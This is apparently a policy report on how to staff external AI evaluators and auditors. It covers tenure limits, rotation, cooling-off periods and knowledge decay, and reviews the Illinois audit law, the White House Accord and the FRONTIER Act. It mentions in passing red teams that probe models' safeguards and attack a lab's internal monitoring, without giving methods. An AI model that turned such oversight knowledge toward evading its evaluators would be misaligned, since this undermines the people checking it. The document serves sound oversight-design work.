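*Understanding school management with public data* (Leaver, Lemos and Scur) provides further evidence that the replacements caused the damage. It found no fall in scores or management quality at schools that kept their headmaster, though those schools may have differed in other ways because headmasters were not retained at random. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores in Chile using the same method, so turnover evidently does not harm schools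 everywhere.

In slides about their study, Akhtari and colleagues weigh a possible benefit of turnover, less entrenchment, against the loss of "general and organization-specific human capital". These are skills useful in any school and knowledge of one particular school, such as which teachers work well together. Brazil's schools seem to have lost both. Headmasters had less experience in the role and teachers had less education, but these differences did not fully account for the lower scores. Staff also reported fewer programs for pupils, less training and less cooperation with one another.

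This kind of turnover is worse than anything a sensible oversight body would plan. Politicians picked many of the replacements, and many people changed jobs within months. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments that lose an election also reshuffle staff before leaving office, so the disruption may begin before the new mayor arrives. An AI institute that replaced one evaluator at a time, with a qualified successor, should lose much less.

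### When losing reappointment is a gain

A term limit removes accumulated skill and the incentive to earn reappointment. For governors, both losses hurt the public, because voters decide who gets another term and generally want good government. An overseer may have to please someone other than the public. Anthropic decides whether METR's access continues and whether to keep paying Accenture. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may decide whether to reappoint the head of an institute. In such cases, the hope of reappointment encourages leniency, so removing it could be worth some loss of skill.

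Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* presents a model in which term limits weaken politicians' incentive to win re-election, so they act more on their own views. Voters can then more easily identify the politicians they disagree with, and a two-term limit can leave voters better off. An oversight body has even more to gain from candor because it hires evaluators for their judgment.

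People who cannot serve another term may also work less. In their last permitted term, American state legislators miss about 12.7% of recorded votes instead of 10% and sponsor about 6% fewer bills, but their positions on the issues do not noticeably change. If evaluators behave the same way, a final term would make them somewhat less diligent without making their verdicts harsher or milder. But voters reelect legislators, so this is weak evidence about an evaluator who has been trying to please a lab. Italian auditors, who depended on their clients for reappointment, produced their best work in their last term.

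A long, nonrenewable term is a common compromise. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve for eight years and cannot serve again. The US Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves for 15 years. Terms of this length give people time to learn the job and use what they learn, and they usually last longer than the politicians who made the appointment stay in office. Because the terms are nonrenewable, nobody can offer a second one in return for a favor.

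The arrangement works only if the appointee is also safe from dismissal. Congress can remove a Comptroller General, but only by impeachment or for listed causes such as neglect of duty. That protection also means that a poor appointee may stay for many years. Appointees can still hope for a later industry job, though that hope is weaker if they are near retirement.

These examples concern the heads of institutions. Most staff at central banks and audit offices have ordinary careers, so the institution keeps its expertise when the head leaves. A similar term could suit the director of a government AI institute who decides whether to publish an unwelcome finding. It would do little to protect METR's evaluators from capture, because their access depends on Anthropic.

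### General skill and knowledge of one lab

An AI evaluator's general skills include designing a fair test, spotting a statistical error and recognizing when a company's conclusion goes beyond its evidence. These skills are useful at any lab and should remain so for many years. Other knowledge applies only to one lab, such as where it stores its safety data, how it monitors its AI agents and which engineers will admit that something is wrong.

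Rotation makes much of this lab-specific knowledge useless, and a limit on an evaluator's whole career can mean losing their general skill too. Some of that skill may be kept if the evaluator moves to another oversight body, as many legislators have moved to another chamber. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house became 150% more frequent between 1994 and 2002.

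Nobody has measured how quickly an AI evaluator's knowledge goes stale, but some kinds must last much longer than others. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may fail on the next model a few months later. Knowledge of a monitoring system stays useful until the company rebuilds the system. Knowledge of what the company promised in earlier risk reports can become more valuable over time, because it helps an evaluator notice when the company has quietly weakened a commitment. A successor can learn about those promises from good records.

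Obsolescence limits how much an evaluator can gain by staying, which the earlier formula for skill and independence ignores. Suppose an evaluator learns about a lab at a steady pace, while existing knowledge loses half its value every h years. After t years, he or she has this share of the most that anyone could accumulate:

share = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of one year, the evaluator reaches 75% of the maximum after two years, so a third year adds only another 12.5 percentage points. With a half-life of four years, reaching 75% takes eight years. Averaged over a whole posting, starting from no knowledge of the lab, the shares are:

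| Assumed half-life of lab-specific knowledge | Two-year posting | Four-year posting | Ten-year posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 years | 15% | 28% | 52% |

Cutting a posting from four years to two reduces average lab-specific knowledge by about 31% if that knowledge has a half-life of one year, and by about 44% if the half-life is four years. Shorter postings therefore lose less knowledge in a fast-changing field than in one where knowledge lasts. Nuclear inspection is closer to the second kind of field, since a reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, so its ten-year limit for inspectors may be too long for AI oversight.

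The least realistic assumption is that learning proceeds at a steady pace. METR completed its assessment of Anthropic's research speed in eleven weeks, though it had already reviewed other work at the company. Skilled evaluators can evidently learn fairly quickly what they need to answer a narrow question, but understanding how a whole company makes safety decisions would presumably take longer.

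Evaluators who return to a lab after a break also have a head start. If knowledge of a lab has a half-life of one year, an evaluator who spends a year elsewhere returns with half of what they knew, or 84% if the half-life is four years. Alternating between two labs would therefore waste less knowledge than a permanent ban on returning, especially if the evaluator's former contacts still work there.

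## Rules, proposals and staffing arithmetic for AI overseers

Labs and evaluators mostly decide for themselves whether an AI evaluator stays at one lab for years, alternates between two or takes a job at one. Lawmakers have begun to regulate who may audit an AI company, but nearly all their rules concern money.

### The Illinois law and the EU's scientific panel

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a company that trains the most advanced models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

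The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. It has no rotation rule, no limit on an auditor's tenure and no cooling-off period, so the same firm can audit a developer every year, and its lead auditor can join the developer the day after signing the report. The developer also chooses the auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report could still lose next year's contract.

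The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the lab would presumably count, but it is unclear whether Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's products or METR's free tokens would.

One modest provision that could help with the revolving door requires each audit report to list everyone who worked on it and describe their conflicts of interest. Developers may redact the published version only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, which don't obviously cover names. If the names are published, outsiders could see how long each auditor had been auditing a lab and check where they went next. State officials will find it harder to check the audit itself, because the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026).

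The European Union's AI Act sets terms for one group of overseers, a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Members must be independent of AI providers, and the European Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms. A member who wants another term therefore has to satisfy the Commission rather than an AI provider. Two years would be short for an evaluator embedded in a company, but panel members judge evidence that others have collected, so they have less to learn about each company.

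### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promise minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors will report to an independent committee of each company's board, according to Mascellino. That lets them take their findings to someone other than the managers whose work they criticize, a safeguard that rotation doesn't provide. But the directors still have a duty to the company, and the accord creates no legal requirements.

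Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It therefore has no rotation or cooling-off rule. A lab could meet the deadline by hiring the firm that helped design its safety controls. Desai is right about the gap, though she runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

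### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the House of Representatives would go much further. It went to committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and whether the developer had followed them.

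Several parts of the bill deal with problems that rotation leaves alone:

- Developers would have to give verifiers the unredacted records and the access to staff and systems that they reasonably need. Developers that refused would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.
- Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, and officials could read the unredacted version.
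- The government could order another assessment to reproduce a finding, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.
- A verifier would lose its license if it lost its independence, or if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards and it had not given proper warning.

The bill's provisions on auditors and verifiers contain no rotation or cooling-off rule. They require the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest, including checks on verifiers' staff and leaders, so the department could add a cooling-off period later. GAO would report every year on the number of verifiers, their ability to meet demand and their independence. Those reports would help determine whether the field was large enough for rotation.

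The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organizations would take the job if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits may help keep American financial auditors honest, and the threat of losing a license would have to keep verifiers honest instead.

### Who should choose and pay?

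Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, considers this the main flaw in licensing. Supporters of private verifiers expect them to understand the technology better than a government agency would, and expect competition to improve their standards. The essay objects that verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they judge.

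Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill to shield developers from liability failed this year, and Virginia is studying the approach. The more a certificate helps a lab in court, the more the lab gains from finding a lenient verifier. Mandatory rotation among five verifiers would not remove that incentive, since each verifier would still want a reputation that attracts the next client.

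The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would provide an incentive and leverage that rotation does not. An insurer that underestimates a lab's risks stands to lose its own money, so it has a reason to want to hear bad news. If a lab could not operate without insurance, the insurer could also demand access to its systems.

Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage and the lab's policy pays out at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million, so the insurer would have far too little reason to spend money looking for the flaw. It would also have to hire evaluators from the same small field, who have the same friends and job prospects.

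A pooled fund would address payment more directly. Labs would pay into it regardless of what their evaluators found, and someone else would choose the evaluators. Anthropic has said it would prefer this kind of arrangement to paying Accenture directly. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers to cover registering them, and Congress could set a larger fee to pay verifiers. The fund's managers would need protection from the labs, because whoever controlled the fund would control every evaluator's income.

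### Checking the auditors' work

A new auditor may be just as careless as the last one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation. Winn's experiment suggests that this kind of supervision could also stop auditors from reducing their effort before a handover.

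Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. This goes beyond AEF-1, which covers only simultaneous employment. They want standard terms of engagement too, so that a lab can't shop around for an auditor who will accept less access. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some people in the field evidently take restrictions on their own careers seriously.

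The wait before joining an auditor would restrict people little if it covered only their former employer, since someone leaving OpenAI could evaluate Google immediately. The wait before joining a lab is more restrictive because labs make up most of an evaluator's job market.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods as the technology changes. They argue that a fixed set of standards would soon be out of date. Rotation depends on something like these shared standards, because if two successive red teams use entirely different methods and the second finds more flaws, the second team can't tell whether the first was lenient or used a different test.

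*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and concludes that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical examinations of AI models, while private auditors could handle company governance and security under public supervision. A public body can have legal powers that no nonprofit has, and rotating a nonprofit's staff does not give it those powers. The paper also estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people for the job.

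### How many people rotation needs

Rotation increases that number, because people who are waiting to return can't fill a post. Let L be the number of labs, k the number of evaluators at each, T the years an evaluator spends in post and C the years he or she must then spend out of it. The total number of people needed is:

people = L × k × (T + C)/T

Placing six evaluators, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, in each of the six labs that signed the accord would create 36 posts. If evaluators spent two years in post and two years out, filling those posts would require 36 × 4/2 = 72 people. METR's website lists 27 technical staff for all of its work. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100, but they also do research and test models from outside the labs.

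If an evaluator needs six months to learn a lab, a quarter of each two-year term goes to learning. On average, nine of the 36 evaluators would still be learning at any time. A one-year term would raise that to 18, and a four-year term would reduce it to 4.5.

The formula also assumes that everyone comes back. With two-year terms, 18 people leave their posts each year. If half of them never return, the oversight bodies must find nine new evaluators a year, in competition with labs that pay more. The NRC needs about 150 resident inspectors and has had trouble filling those posts even with extra pay. In Illinois, the 2028 start date gives the field only about a year and a half to build enough expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

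Money is a smaller obstacle. If every departing evaluator received $300,000 a year during a two-year ban on lab jobs, and 36 people were under the ban at any time, the payments would cost $10.8 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its arrangement with Accenture. Paid waiting periods look affordable, but they don't increase the number of qualified people.

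### Keeping people in the field

Evaluators can spend their time out from one lab evaluating others. If they go straight from one lab to the next, 36 people can fill 36 posts. With six labs and two-year terms, nobody would have to return to the same lab for ten years.

| Design for 36 posts | People needed | Evaluators past the learning period |
|---|---|---|
| Two years in post, two years out | 72 | 27 |
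| The same, with a three-month overlap | about 82 | about 31 |
| Four years in post, two years out | 54 | 31.5 |
| Two years, then straight to another lab | 36 | 27 |
| Two years, six-month gap, then another lab | 45 | 27 |
| Four years, six-month gap, then another lab | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Small standing core plus a rotating red team | 40 | 33 |

These figures are averages, and every row except the last assumes that learning a lab takes six months. If skills carry over well from lab to lab, the designs that keep people in the field would do better than the table shows. But those designs do nothing about a shared outlook or the hope of a job somewhere in the industry.

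Staggering the terms requires no extra evaluators. If six evaluators with two-year terms all started on the same day, the lab would deal only with beginners for the next six months. If one is replaced every four months instead, only one or two are learning at any time. With staggered terms, though, a team that has grown too close to the lab can pass on its attitudes to each newcomer.

Overlapping handovers have the same drawback, and they require more people. If each successor arrives three months early, the average number of people at work rises from 36 to 41. But newcomers then spend half their learning period beside somebody who knows the lab. An oversight body short of staff could reserve overlaps for the lead evaluator, whose knowledge is probably the hardest to write down.

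A successor can also recheck a random sample of the predecessor's findings. This takes some staff time but no extra posts. As with auditors, a successor from another organization would have less reason to hide the predecessor's mistakes.

Two evaluators from different bodies could check each other without waiting for a handover. If a second body sent its own six people to each lab, every number in the table would double, and the first design would need 144 people. Splitting the existing six into two teams of three would avoid that, but each team would have time for fewer questions. Both teams should separately answer at least one important question, or nobody can compare their judgments.

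### Fresh red teams beside a standing core

A red-teamer who tries to get weapon instructions out of a model can start with much less knowledge of the lab than someone who judges its safety decisions. An oversight body could therefore keep two core evaluators of the six at each lab for six years, followed by two years out, and move the other four, the red-teamers, to a new lab every year. The 12 core posts would need 16 people and the 24 red-team posts would need 24, for a total of 40. If red-teamers need only a month to become useful at a new lab, 33 of the 36 evaluators would be past the learning period on average. The one-month figure is a guess, and it would be too short for a red team attacking a lab's internal monitoring, as METR has done at Anthropic.

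The evidence for fresh red teams is indirect and mixed. Florida's restaurant inspectors reported more violations when they were new to a site, but in the experiment by Bowlin and colleagues, rotation hurt the work of auditors who were already skeptical, as red-teamers should be. An institute could test fresh teams fairly easily by giving the same model to a returning team and a new one of similar skill, keeping them apart, and counting the distinct flaws each found. It could do this for many kinds of attack on a single model, so the small number of labs would matter less.

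The core evaluators would remain exposed to cultural capture for six years. They would also judge whether risk reports were convincing, and sympathy for a lab is harder to detect in those judgments than in red-team results. Their work would therefore need the closest outside review.

### Secrets that move with evaluators

Rotating evaluators among labs requires fewer people but gives each evaluator access to more labs' secrets. In the design with two years in post and two years out, each lab could deal with the same 12 people indefinitely, and each of them would know only that lab. If 36 evaluators instead rotate through all six labs, each will have worked in every lab by the eleventh year. One careless or dishonest evaluator, or one hacked account, could then harm several companies at once.

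An evaluator who had read what Anthropic redacted about its algorithmic progress and then moved on to evaluating OpenAI could reveal a promising method just by asking whether OpenAI had tried it. The evaluator would have to choose every question to avoid such leaks, which would make the OpenAI evaluation worse.

Secrets lose value with time, so a gap between labs helps. If half of their value disappears each year, about 71% is left after a six-month gap and 50% after a one-year gap. With two-year terms, the six-month gap raises the number of people needed from 36 to 45, and the one-year gap raises it to 54. Evaluators could spend the gap designing tests, training newcomers or rechecking old findings that contain no rival's secrets. Some information, such as an unpatched weakness in a lab's security, might remain dangerous for longer.

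Labs can also limit what each evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize it. Core evaluators who stay at one lab could read that material, while the rotating red team works without it. But a small group makes it easier for one friendship to influence a conclusion, and an AI summary is useful only if the evaluator has reason to trust the system that wrote it.

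Under the Illinois law, a new auditor might also be unable to reconstruct how the last one reached a conclusion. The law lets a developer stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, and it requires the developer to keep the unredacted report but not the auditor's working papers. The FRONTIER Act would require both the licensed verifier and the developer to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A locked archive at the lab, which successors could read but not copy, would preserve the evidence without sending it from one company to another.

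METR already does some of this mixing, with staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI. Separate teams would limit how much each evaluator knew about both companies, but they would also prevent the direct comparisons that make experience at several labs valuable, such as noticing that one company skips a safety check its rival treats as routine. An evaluator could still pass on the general lesson that the check is worth doing without describing how the rival does it.
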